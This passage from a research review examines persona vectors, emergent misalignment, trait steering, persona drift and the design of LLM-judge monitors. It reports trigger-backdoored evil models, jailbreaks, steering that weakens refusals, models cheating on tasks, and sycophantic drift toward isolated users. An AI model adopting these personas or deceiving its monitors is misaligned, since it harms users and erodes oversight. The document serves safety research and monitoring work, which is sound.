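Chen and colleagues demonstrated their method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used the vectors to steer models, monitor changes in character during fine-tuning and filter out harmful training data. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) separately tested monitoring on a model trained to act evil only when given a trigger. The projection onto the evil vector rose sharply with the trigger, and higher projections went with more evil answers. In another model, trained to be evil all the time, jailbreaks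 (prompts designed to get around safety training) also raised the projection if they invited the model to take on an evil character. The projection stayed near its normal level when direct malicious requests failed. Both personas were trained deliberately, so this is weaker evidence about personas that arise by accident.

### Evidence for one bad character

The best-known evidence for a general bad character comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in these versions than in the original. They chose 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

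OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest misalignment feature it found the "toxic persona". This feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the version trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal information.

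The feature's activity also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on OpenAI's misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on programming tasks and scored 0% on the same test. Training one misaligned version on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to 0%. This quick recovery is easier to explain if the bad training mostly switched the model to another character than if it changed many separate traits.

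However, the other nine features point to more than one harmful character. Several concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. The ten features were more similar to one another than random features are, but not identical. The search may also have favoured a general feature, because the researchers chose features by their effect on a single misalignment score. A feature for quiet deceit might have scored low on a test for openly malicious answers.

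Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a shared character in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful training. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sports, and found the main directions of difference for each. The directions for different subjects overlapped at 0.51 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

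Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout training on bad data. The model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model that had not been trained on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked learning from the bad data in general, not just the broader misalignment.

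In AMPD terms, a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers is closer to disinhibition than to antagonism. Nadaf's shared core also has eight directions, so it could represent more than one trait.

A third study suggests that similar components cause misalignment in differently trained models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked the attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much they pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.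 The drop was smaller for medicine, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads instead lowered the rate to 33.5%. All of these rates come from only nine questions.

Studies by Nadaf and by Haseeb and Tahir show that similar bad behaviour on different subjects has a common mechanism, but not whether different harmful traits are separate. A reckless doctor and a reckless financial adviser share a trait, so we would expect some overlap between them even if recklessness and cruelty were entirely separate.

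### Do vectors for different traits overlap?

A more direct test compares the vectors for different traits. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.75 between *calm* and *dependable*, 0.64 between *outgoing* and *careless*, and −0.71 between *calm* and *careless*. The researchers attribute these links to stereotypes in the training text, where calm characters are often reliable too.

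*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap among vectors for the Big Five, with an average similarity of about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. These averages may make the traits look more independent than they are, because positive and negative similarities cancel out. The neuroticism vector, for example, had negative similarity with the conscientiousness and extraversion vectors in every model. The Big Five are also broad traits that psychologists designed to be fairly distinct, so the facets of antagonism might overlap far more.

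Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared evil with three other traits during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, but not yet for every trait. The evil vector reached its full effect early, whereas the humorous vector still barely worked at the end. The evil and impolite traits changed in parallel, and the researchers suggest the two may be intertwined. A detector for evil might therefore raise false alarms about rudeness.

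They also sorted the kinds of evil that went into the vector into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks after a challenge to one's ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Ego-driven and idealistic evil were rare in the model's answers throughout pretraining, while sadism became more common early on. The choice of prompts partly explains this pattern. A vector built from few examples of ego-driven evil may be poor at detecting it, and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which followed a rejection, was arguably of this kind.

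### Exploitation without deception?

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) makes the strongest claim that antagonistic traits are separate. Berg and Lulla steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features chosen for their connection to the Dark Triad. To find these features, they had the model explain its view of each of 140 questionnaire items, first as a ruthless manipulator and then as a kind, ethical person. The three features that best distinguished the two sets of answers concerned manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences. For comparison, they also picked three features by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic".

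Berg and Lulla then tested the model with the SD3, an empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas, 12 short scenarios they wrote themselves, and a deception game. The scenarios cover exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity, and are scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker choices. In the game, which resembles the one Lulla and colleagues used, the model recommends one of two options to another player. The table shows averages over five runs per condition.

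| Measure | No steering | Steered with the three contrast features | Steered away from those features | Steered with the three keyword features | Told to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Scenarios (1 to 5) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
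| Harm accepted for a small benefit | 20% | 48% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| Harm accepted for a large benefit | 20% | 50% | 36% | 56% | 50% |
| Deception game | Baseline | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Steering with the contrast features more than doubled the model's callousness and made its choices in the scenarios more exploitative. For example, its score for claiming credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4. Cognitive empathy fell only slightly. Scores stayed at 1.00 in the two deception scenarios, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may have separate pathways in the model, and suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more strongly than kindness.

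The deception game gives this idea little support because it is probably an insensitive test. The model's answers did not change even when Berg and Lulla told it to be Machiavellian, an instruction that pushed most of the other scores close to the maximum. The model also kept recommending option B when they swapped the payoffs of the two options. A player who lies for gain would have changed the message, so the game seems to have measured a preference for option B rather than honesty.

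The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because the instruction did change their scores. Assuming the model gave a valid answer to every scenario, the average of 4.83 over 12 scenarios means a total of about 58 out of 60. If the two deception scenarios had stayed at 1, the total could not have exceeded 52. They can therefore detect a dark persona, but steering left their scores unchanged while changing scores on other scenarios.

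But two scenarios are very few, and both started at the bottom of the scale. The four scenarios with the largest reported increases all started at 2. Steering may not have been strong enough to change the choices that the model initially rated least acceptable.

Some deception is also counted under other labels. Berg and Lulla count letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation, and this rose from 2.00 to 3.60. In one of the dilemmas, the steered model became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Claiming credit for a team's work is also dishonest. Steering made the model more deceitful in these ways, so the separation may be between passive or self-serving dishonesty and more direct lies.

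Berg and Lulla also steered with each contrast feature on its own. The manipulation feature increased exploitation without affecting aggression or callousness, while the feature for acting without consequences increased both. This suggests some separation between the traits, but each category has only two or three scenarios. Steering with all three features together produced an increase of 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 total of the separate increases (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although the researchers say the combined effect was larger than the sum. However, scores on a few scenarios changed only when all three features were active.

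The results on the moral dilemmas are hard to interpret because the model accepted more harm whether Berg and Lulla steered towards the dark features, steered away from them or used the keyword features. Perhaps almost any disturbance has this effect. Steering with random features would have tested this, but none of the conditions did so.

### Why an effect size of 10.62 is misleading

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of d = 10.62 for the scenarios. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, so this looks extraordinary. The formula is

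d = (difference between the averages) / (typical spread within each group)

The averages differ by 0.77 points. The spread was 0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it, or about 0.07 combined, and 0.77 / 0.07 is roughly 11. (The unrounded figures give 10.62.)

The spread here reflects only how much one model's answers varied across five runs of the same test, whereas in a study of people it reflects how much individuals differ. The five runs are nearly identical, so the spread is tiny and d becomes huge. With no randomness, the spread would be zero and d would be infinite. The reported d for the Machiavellian instruction is 106.89.

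If the same 0.77-point shift occurred among people whose scores had a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.6, d would be about 1.3. The method that gives 10.62 would also give a d of about 10 for the "modest" fall in cognitive empathy, an ability that Berg and Lulla describe as largely intact.

The large d shows that the shift was not random variation between runs, but not that it was large in practice or would occur in another model. The raw difference is more informative. Steering moved the average by about a fifth of the scale, and four of the 12 scenarios account for roughly three-quarters of the change.

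### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues tested many more traits, though in smaller models. They scored how strongly Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b expressed each of 53 traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without steering by a persona vector. They call a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it scored below 70 without steering but rose by at least 10 points with it. A trait is intractable if it scored below 70 and steering hardly changed it, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

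| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General, including evil and the Big Five (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary-school teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

(The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the table leaves out evil, which needed a different method.)

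A psychologist who had not seen these results rated seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. All six natural traits were among the desirable ones, and none of the undesirable traits was natural in either model. The seventh, exploring a patient's problem with open questions, was steerable, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. The models' default behaviour therefore matched one expert's idea of a good clinician quite closely, at least on test questions. Steering could still produce most of the undesirable traits, including excessive intimacy and premature reassurance.

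To see how traits combine, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits, 171 in all. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, all of which paired two steerable traits, both became much weaker than when steered alone. These totals don't directly test whether the harmful traits are all expressions of one bad character, because the 19 traits also include harmless ones such as optimism and humour. If the harmful traits did share one character, we would expect them to strengthen each other.

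Zeng and colleagues suggest that natural traits act as anchors, but a natural trait is already strong without steering, so it loses less when a second vector interferes. Steering with two vectors at full strength also disturbs the model more than steering with one, which may explain some of the collapses. The study didn't include random vectors of the same size, so its results don't rule this out.

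For evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples, so the researchers built a vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less ethical and added it to the original model. This raised the original's evil score to 61.6 out of 100 at the most effective setting. Scores varied widely (standard deviation 44), and in some cases the model's written reasoning identified that the answer was becoming harmful and the model changed course. A model that refuses to act evil can therefore still have an internal direction for evil. Detectors may be hardest to build for the models that most often refuse to show a trait, unless a related model that refuses less is available.

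These results describe how models respond to steering, and Zeng and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism. The LLM judge for both models was gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models, and this could have biased the scores it gave its own answers.

### Prompted personas

Prompting is a simpler way to look for separate traits because it doesn't require access to activations. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, which O'Brien and colleagues later used to test their model with the made-up word. TRAIT expands 71 items from a Big Five questionnaire and the SD3 into 8,000 everyday situations, each with four possible actions. Models refused to answer nearly half of the questions in the original questionnaires, but only about 3% of those in TRAIT.

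Lee and colleagues could prompt models into many personalities but not into high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. That result is now largely outdated, because a model that O'Brien and colleagues had specially trained scored near the top of the psychopathy scale when its made-up word was present. In 2026, Popa and colleagues still found that psychopathy shifted less, and less consistently, than Machiavellianism and narcissism when they changed the situation described in the prompt. Psychopathy may be a separate trait inside the models, or safety training may suppress callous or violent answers more than boastful or scheming ones.

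### The same persona can be safe or dangerous

Li and colleagues tested whether prompting and steering produce the same persona, using 25 personas, most of them combinations of high and low Big Five traits. They gave each persona to four models in three ways: with a short description, with a description and five harmless sample conversations, and with steering. They then sent the models harmful requests and measured how often the answers were unsafe.

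| Model | Description only | Description and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method for Llama, but description alone was the most dangerous for Gemma and both Qwen models. When Li and colleagues used descriptions, the same personas tended to be dangerous in every model. Low conscientiousness was the most dangerous single trait in Llama and Gemma and among the top two in both Qwen models. In Llama, it led to unsafe answers 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a psychopathic persona. Low conscientiousness is the normal trait closest to disinhibition, which the Dark Triad only partly covers. A safety test limited to the Dark Triad could therefore miss one of the riskiest personas.

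The safety ranking of personas could reverse under steering. A persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness was among the safest in Llama when Li and colleagues described it in words. When they produced it by steering, it gave unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, more than any other persona, including one that combined all three dark traits. The reversal remained when they matched the two methods for how clearly the persona showed in harmless conversations, which suggests that steering wasn't simply stronger. In that comparison, the persona gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when described and 81.8% when steered.

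The likely reason is that the conscientiousness vector in Llama points partly away from the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector makes the model more thorough and less likely to refuse, so it carries out harmful requests carefully. This explanation works for single traits in Llama but less well for combinations of traits or other models. The reversal also appeared in one model that reasons in writing before it answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but not clearly in another, QwQ-32B.

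The experiment also could not separate Machiavellianism from narcissism under steering. Li and colleagues built their dark personas from Big Five traits, and these two had the same Big Five profile, so steering applied the same combination of vectors to both. The two personas differed only in the wording of their descriptions and examples.

Li and colleagues also compared the activations from the three methods in the layers most relevant to safety. The two kinds of prompting produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, but steering produced very different ones, at 0.11 to 0.20. A detector tested only on prompted personas may therefore miss a persona with the same name that arose in another way.

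## Can clinical traits help to detect persona drift?

A monitor can detect persona drift by measuring how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona, without identifying the character it is turning into. Lu and colleagues do this with a direction in the model's activations that they call the Assistant Axis. Their method uses no clinical terms and works fairly well, so clinical traits are only worth using if they add something to it.

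### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it answered questions as itself. They then subtracted the average of the role vectors from answers in which the model had fully taken on another character:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

Persona vectors come from the same kind of subtraction, but the axis contrasts the assistant with hundreds of other roles. The axis is close to the main direction along which the roles differed, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models. Traits such as *transparent* and *grounded* lie towards the assistant's end of the axis, and *enigmatic*, *subversive* and *dramatic* lie towards the other.

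To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate significantly. The steered models usually still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played a violent environmental extremist, steering changed its suggestion from vandalism to boycotts.

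*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis. In experiments of this kind, any vector that partly lines up with the axis will move activations along it, whatever else it does to the model. The researchers therefore compared each feature's effect with the effect expected from random features that line up with the axis equally well.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each tested model had 100 conversations of each type, lasting up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three different language models playing the user. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved much further away when the user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

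The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message alone predicted the position of the next answer with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change since the previous answer (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

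These results suggest that the model mostly responds to what the user has just written, rather than changing slowly as the word "drift" implies. It can also return to the assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information and gave unethical advice, but it was back in the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns.

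Coding may be less safe than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. Compacting the session's context did not reliably reset the persona, but inserting a single "anchor" largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, which is not necessarily harmful.

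### Distance from the assistant and harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harm. They gave a model one of 275 roles and asked it an unrelated question, then made a harmful request in the next turn, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests. Distance from the assistant in the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

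Harmful replies were very rare when the model was close to the assistant's end of the axis. Closeness is therefore good evidence of safety, but distance is much weaker evidence of danger. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, and *demon* produced more harmful replies. A monitor that measures only distance would treat the two alike. (These were also induced personas, so the correlation may differ for unprompted drift.)

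Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift, with a method called activation capping. They set a minimum value for the projection onto the axis and corrected any activation that fell below it:

new activation = old activation + (minimum − projection) × axis

where the axis has a length of 1. If the minimum is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the method adds 1.5 times the axis. If the projection is already above 2, nothing changes.

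The researchers applied this to eight layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama, setting the minimum close to the default assistant's average. Harmful replies to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best of many settings they tried, so the figure may slightly overstate the reduction.

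The evidence on unprompted drift consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who had decided never to speak to anyone else. With capping, Qwen was more measured in the first conversation and suggested contact with other people in the second.

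Capping makes the same correction whether the model is drifting toward an angel persona or a demon persona. Trait scores could distinguish the two, because a demon should score high on antagonism and an angel should score low. The scores could also come from transcripts, which many more people can read than a model's activations.

### What observers notice

Psychologists already have methods for rating other people's personalities. *Interpersonal Problems and the Alternative Model of Personality Disorders* describes a German interview for Criterion A with 28 open questions. Clinicians' ratings of its parts agree closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.79 to 0.92. But someone rating a finished transcript can't ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear, as the interviewer can.

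The closest research on language models concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which is neither a personality disorder nor an AMPD trait. In these studies, "drift" means the fading of a persona the researchers assigned, which is nearly the opposite of an assistant losing its default persona. The studies are still useful because the researchers tracked a persona over time with a clinical scale that has both self-report and observer forms.

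In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. At three points in an 18-turn conversation, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire and three LLM judges rated the transcript, with both measures scored from 0 to 36. Self-reports from the high-symptom personas rose by 0.2 points over the conversation, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have seen almost no change.

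The persona may have been wearing off, but *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a follow-up by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), suggests that it may have persisted with fewer chances to show itself as the conversation moved to other subjects. In free conversation about a school day, the judges' ratings of high-symptom personas fell by 4.0 points. The ratings fell by only 0.1 when the researchers used fixed questions that kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. A monitor could similarly miss a harmful persona that was still present if the user changed the subject.

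The follow-up also tested models whose only persona instruction was "You are a student". These models rated themselves at 18.2, about the same as the moderate-symptom personas, but the judges rated them at 4.4. If the judges were right, a monitor based on self-reports would have flagged models that showed very few symptoms.

Some evidence supports the judges' ratings. Five psychologists rated 20 of the models' written accounts of a workday, and their average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (intraclass correlation 0.95, 95% interval 0.57 to 0.99). However, the sample included six accounts from each of the three symptom levels, and raters agree more easily when cases differ this much. These were also single accounts, not conversations. In the 18-turn conversations, agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 at the first assessment to 0.69 at the last, so ratings may be least reliable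 late in a conversation, when drift is most likely.

### Using ratings to correct a persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a working monitor. Four LLM judges rated 18 ADHD symptoms after every four turns of a 28-turn conversation, giving a total between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared several ways of slowing this decline, some used on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting point.

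Repeating the whole persona description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Using the ratings to decide when to intervene had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. In the best method, another language model compared each symptom's current rating with its starting value and wrote a specific instruction to correct the changes, which slowed the decline by 87%.

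This is some of the better evidence for a detailed trait profile. Activation capping resembles the general reminder because it pulls the model back towards the assistant whatever has gone wrong. A developer who knew that deceitfulness had risen but callousness had not could make a more specific correction. But the successful method also used an extra model and had more information about the conversation, and Leins and colleagues judged it on the same 18 symptoms it was meant to correct. No humans checked the ratings, and the four judges were the same models that played the personas.

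### Can language models recognise personality disorder?

ADHD symptoms such as losing things are fairly easy to describe. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models and six experienced clinicians a harder task. They read life-story interviews with seven Polish speakers: three with borderline personality disorder, three with narcissistic personality disorder and one who was healthy. Each clinician read every interview once, and each model read every interview three times.

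The two Gemini Pro models averaged 65.5% across diagnosis and severity, compared with 43.6% for the clinicians. This comparison favours the models because it is between the best two of 16 and the average clinician. On diagnosis alone, most models scored 57.1% and the clinicians averaged 51.4%. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.11), perhaps because they would normally meet a patient before diagnosing them.

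The models nearly always recognised borderline disorder but identified narcissistic disorder in only 3.5% of attempts (5 of 144). All five correct identifications came from the Gemini Pro models. The clinicians identified it in 33.3% of attempts (6 of 18). However, the models judged the severity of these patients' problems correctly 41% of the time, compared with 22% for the clinicians.

Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models noticed the problem and avoided the word. Developers train models to be agreeable, and "narcissist" is an insult in everyday speech. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a model can detect that somebody is seriously unwell without recognising the pattern. The result also depends on only three narcissistic patients. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) is more optimistic, and concludes from other research that language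 models may be able to score narcissistic tendencies reliably.

If the models do avoid the label, a monitor should ask about behaviour instead. "Does the assistant claim credit for the user's work?" is easier to answer without insulting anyone than "Is the assistant narcissistic?" Drożdż and colleagues did not test this kind of question, so we don't know how much it would help.

The models were also overconfident. They never described a diagnosis as a guess, while the clinicians did so 19% of the time. But this may depend on the response options they are given. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated three simulated psychiatric interviews on 100 items and could mark an item as "not assessable". They did this more often than 108 early-career clinicians, even for items that a transcript could answer (19.4% against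 11.4%). The clinicians more often inferred symptoms that were not there. The comparison isn't quite even, because the clinicians had watched video recordings, but the models clearly did report missing evidence.

Antagonism may still be hard to rate, as Ringwald and colleagues found with people's diaries. But an AI transcript can include the lie or threat itself, which a person may leave out of their diary.

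### An illustrative monitor

No published study seems to have applied the full AMPD trait set to drifting or induced personas. Burgin's Open University essay is only a proposal, and Hamalwa's PID-5 scores are self-reports from unmodified models. The following monitor is therefore an illustration, with invented descriptions and scores.

The developer first turns facets into behaviour that a judge can find in a transcript.

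| Facet | Domain | Example of a score of 0 | Example of a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulativeness | Antagonism | Gives reasons and accepts a refusal | Uses guilt or fear to make the user comply |
| Deceitfulness | Antagonism | Reports a failed test as failed | Hides the failure or invents a result |
| Callousness | Antagonism | Responds to a user's distress | Mocks a user who is clearly distressed |
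| Risk taking | Disinhibition | Checks for permission before deleting files | Deletes files despite a warning |
| Depressivity | Negative affectivity | Describes an error calmly | Insults itself and abandons the task |
| Withdrawal | Detachment | Engages with the user's problem | Repeatedly cuts off a user who needs help |
| Unusual beliefs | Psychoticism | Drops a claim when the evidence contradicts it | Insists on a bizarre claim that the user never made |

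The list includes callousness and risk taking, although neither counts towards a PID-5 domain score. The judge can also answer "no opportunity". For example, if a model has had no test results to report, the judge can't tell whether it would hide a failure, and a score of 0 would wrongly count as evidence of honesty.

Several judges from different companies then rate a few turns at a time, without seeing earlier ratings. They need to see the model's actions as well as its explanations, because the explanations may be misleading. If the judges' average rating for manipulativeness is 0 in the opening turns, 0.3 in the middle and 1.8 at the end, while the other six facets stay at 0, the average for manipulativeness over the whole conversation is only 0.7, and the average over all seven facets is 0.1. The latest ratings are more informative than these averages, and so are the highest ones, as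 with rare harm across many conversations.

People have to rate a sample of the same transcripts, since model judges can agree with one another and still share a bias. Kappa is a better measure of agreement than the percentage of matching answers because it corrects for chance. A judge and a person who each flagged 5% of conversations at random would still match 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The sample should also include plenty of borderline cases. Developers could produce some by prompting models with graded descriptions, like those in *MindShift* (2025) for traits such as cynicism, but they would also need examples of unprompted drift.

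The next decision is how far a score must move to trigger an intervention. Leins and colleagues intervened when a score had moved by about one standard deviation of the starting scores, roughly 4.3 points. Two independent draws from the same normal distribution would differ by at least that much nearly half the time. Scores from the same conversation are more alike, so false alarms would be less common, but the threshold was still very sensitive. In the group that received reminders only when needed, at least half of the conversations triggered all five possible reminders.

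Checking a conversation repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, seven checks will produce at least one false alarm in about 30% of ordinary conversations (1 − 0.95⁷). The relevant error rate is therefore the rate for a whole conversation.

### Why most alarms would be false

Like a test for personality disorder, even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

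correct share = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity is the share of drifting conversations that the monitor flags, specificity is the share of ordinary conversations that it doesn't flag, and the base rate is the share of all conversations that drift. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations drift, and the monitor has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 drifting conversations, but also 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%.

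Catching every drifting conversation would raise this share only to about 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% would bring it to 48%, so a developer should probably work on reducing false alarms first.

Two monitors could also be combined, with the Assistant Axis used to select conversations in which the model has moved away from its default and LLM judges rating only those. If both monitors had the error rates above and their errors were unrelated, about three-quarters of the final alarms would be correct, but the pair would miss 19 of the 100 drifting conversations instead of 10. Their errors may overlap less than those of two LLM judges because one monitor uses activations and the other uses text. Some overlap would remain, since an unusual but harmless conversation could cause false alarms in both.

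How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. A quiet reminder to the model has very little downside, but having a person read a private conversation takes time and reduces the user's privacy.

### Are traits better than a simpler score?

A developer could leave out the clinical traits and ask a judge whether each reply is harmful. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) did this with Replika, a companion app, in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They simulated users with conditions such as depression and eating disorders, and collected 1,674 replies in deliberately risky situations. An LLM judge labelled 15.2% of the replies harmful. The rate was 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten.

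Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity (39.8%) and caring (20.7%), and they almost never expressed disapproval. A monitor that looks for antagonism would probably miss this warmth, along with sycophancy and Qwen's promise to stay forever with an isolated user. A trait monitor would need an extra item for warm encouragement of self-destructive behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that a single score might capture most of what changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how four models' traits changed during fine-tuning on seven datasets. One direction in trait space accounted for about 80% of the variation in these changes, and it mainly corresponded to becoming less harmless and less helpful. If drift within a conversation is similar, measuring separate traits would add fairly little. But fine-tuning on bad data is a different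 process from a long conversation with a distressed user, and the remaining 20% could include the difference between a reckless model and a deceitful one.

Other results support keeping the scores separate. When O'Brien and colleagues put their model into its harmful state, some Big Five traits rose and others fell, so they reported each trait separately instead of averaging them. A developer could reverse some of the scales before averaging, but would have to know in advance which ones.

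The trait monitor is also not very different from a plain checklist. Once "deceitfulness" becomes "hides a failed test", any engineer could have written the item. The clinical model adds the grouping, which implies that a language model that hides a failed test is also more likely to manipulate its user later. These behaviours tend to occur together in people. If they don't in language models, the domain names would add nothing to the checklist.

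Researchers could test whether clinical traits help to detect persona drift by having the same judges rate only the early part of each conversation with three instruments: the trait scale, an ungrouped checklist of the same length, and a single harm score. People who had not seen these ratings would then judge whether the later part was harmful. The researchers should fit their predictions on some models and check them on others. Traits would be worth the extra effort if they predicted later harm better than the two simpler instruments and the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

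Such a study would need many conversations. If 1% drift and one in five of those becomes harmful, 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain only 20 harmful ones. Researchers could find more harmful ones by choosing emotional or philosophical conversations, as Lu and colleagues did, but they would then have to measure the false-alarm rate separately on ordinary conversations.

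## Where does the clinical analogy fail?

Trait scores won't show that a language model has anything like a personality disorder, even if they predict harm. A personality disorder also requires impaired functioning and a pattern that is pervasive, inflexible and stable since early in life. Some of these requirements apply fairly well to models, but others lose their meaning or even reverse.

### The requirements of a personality disorder

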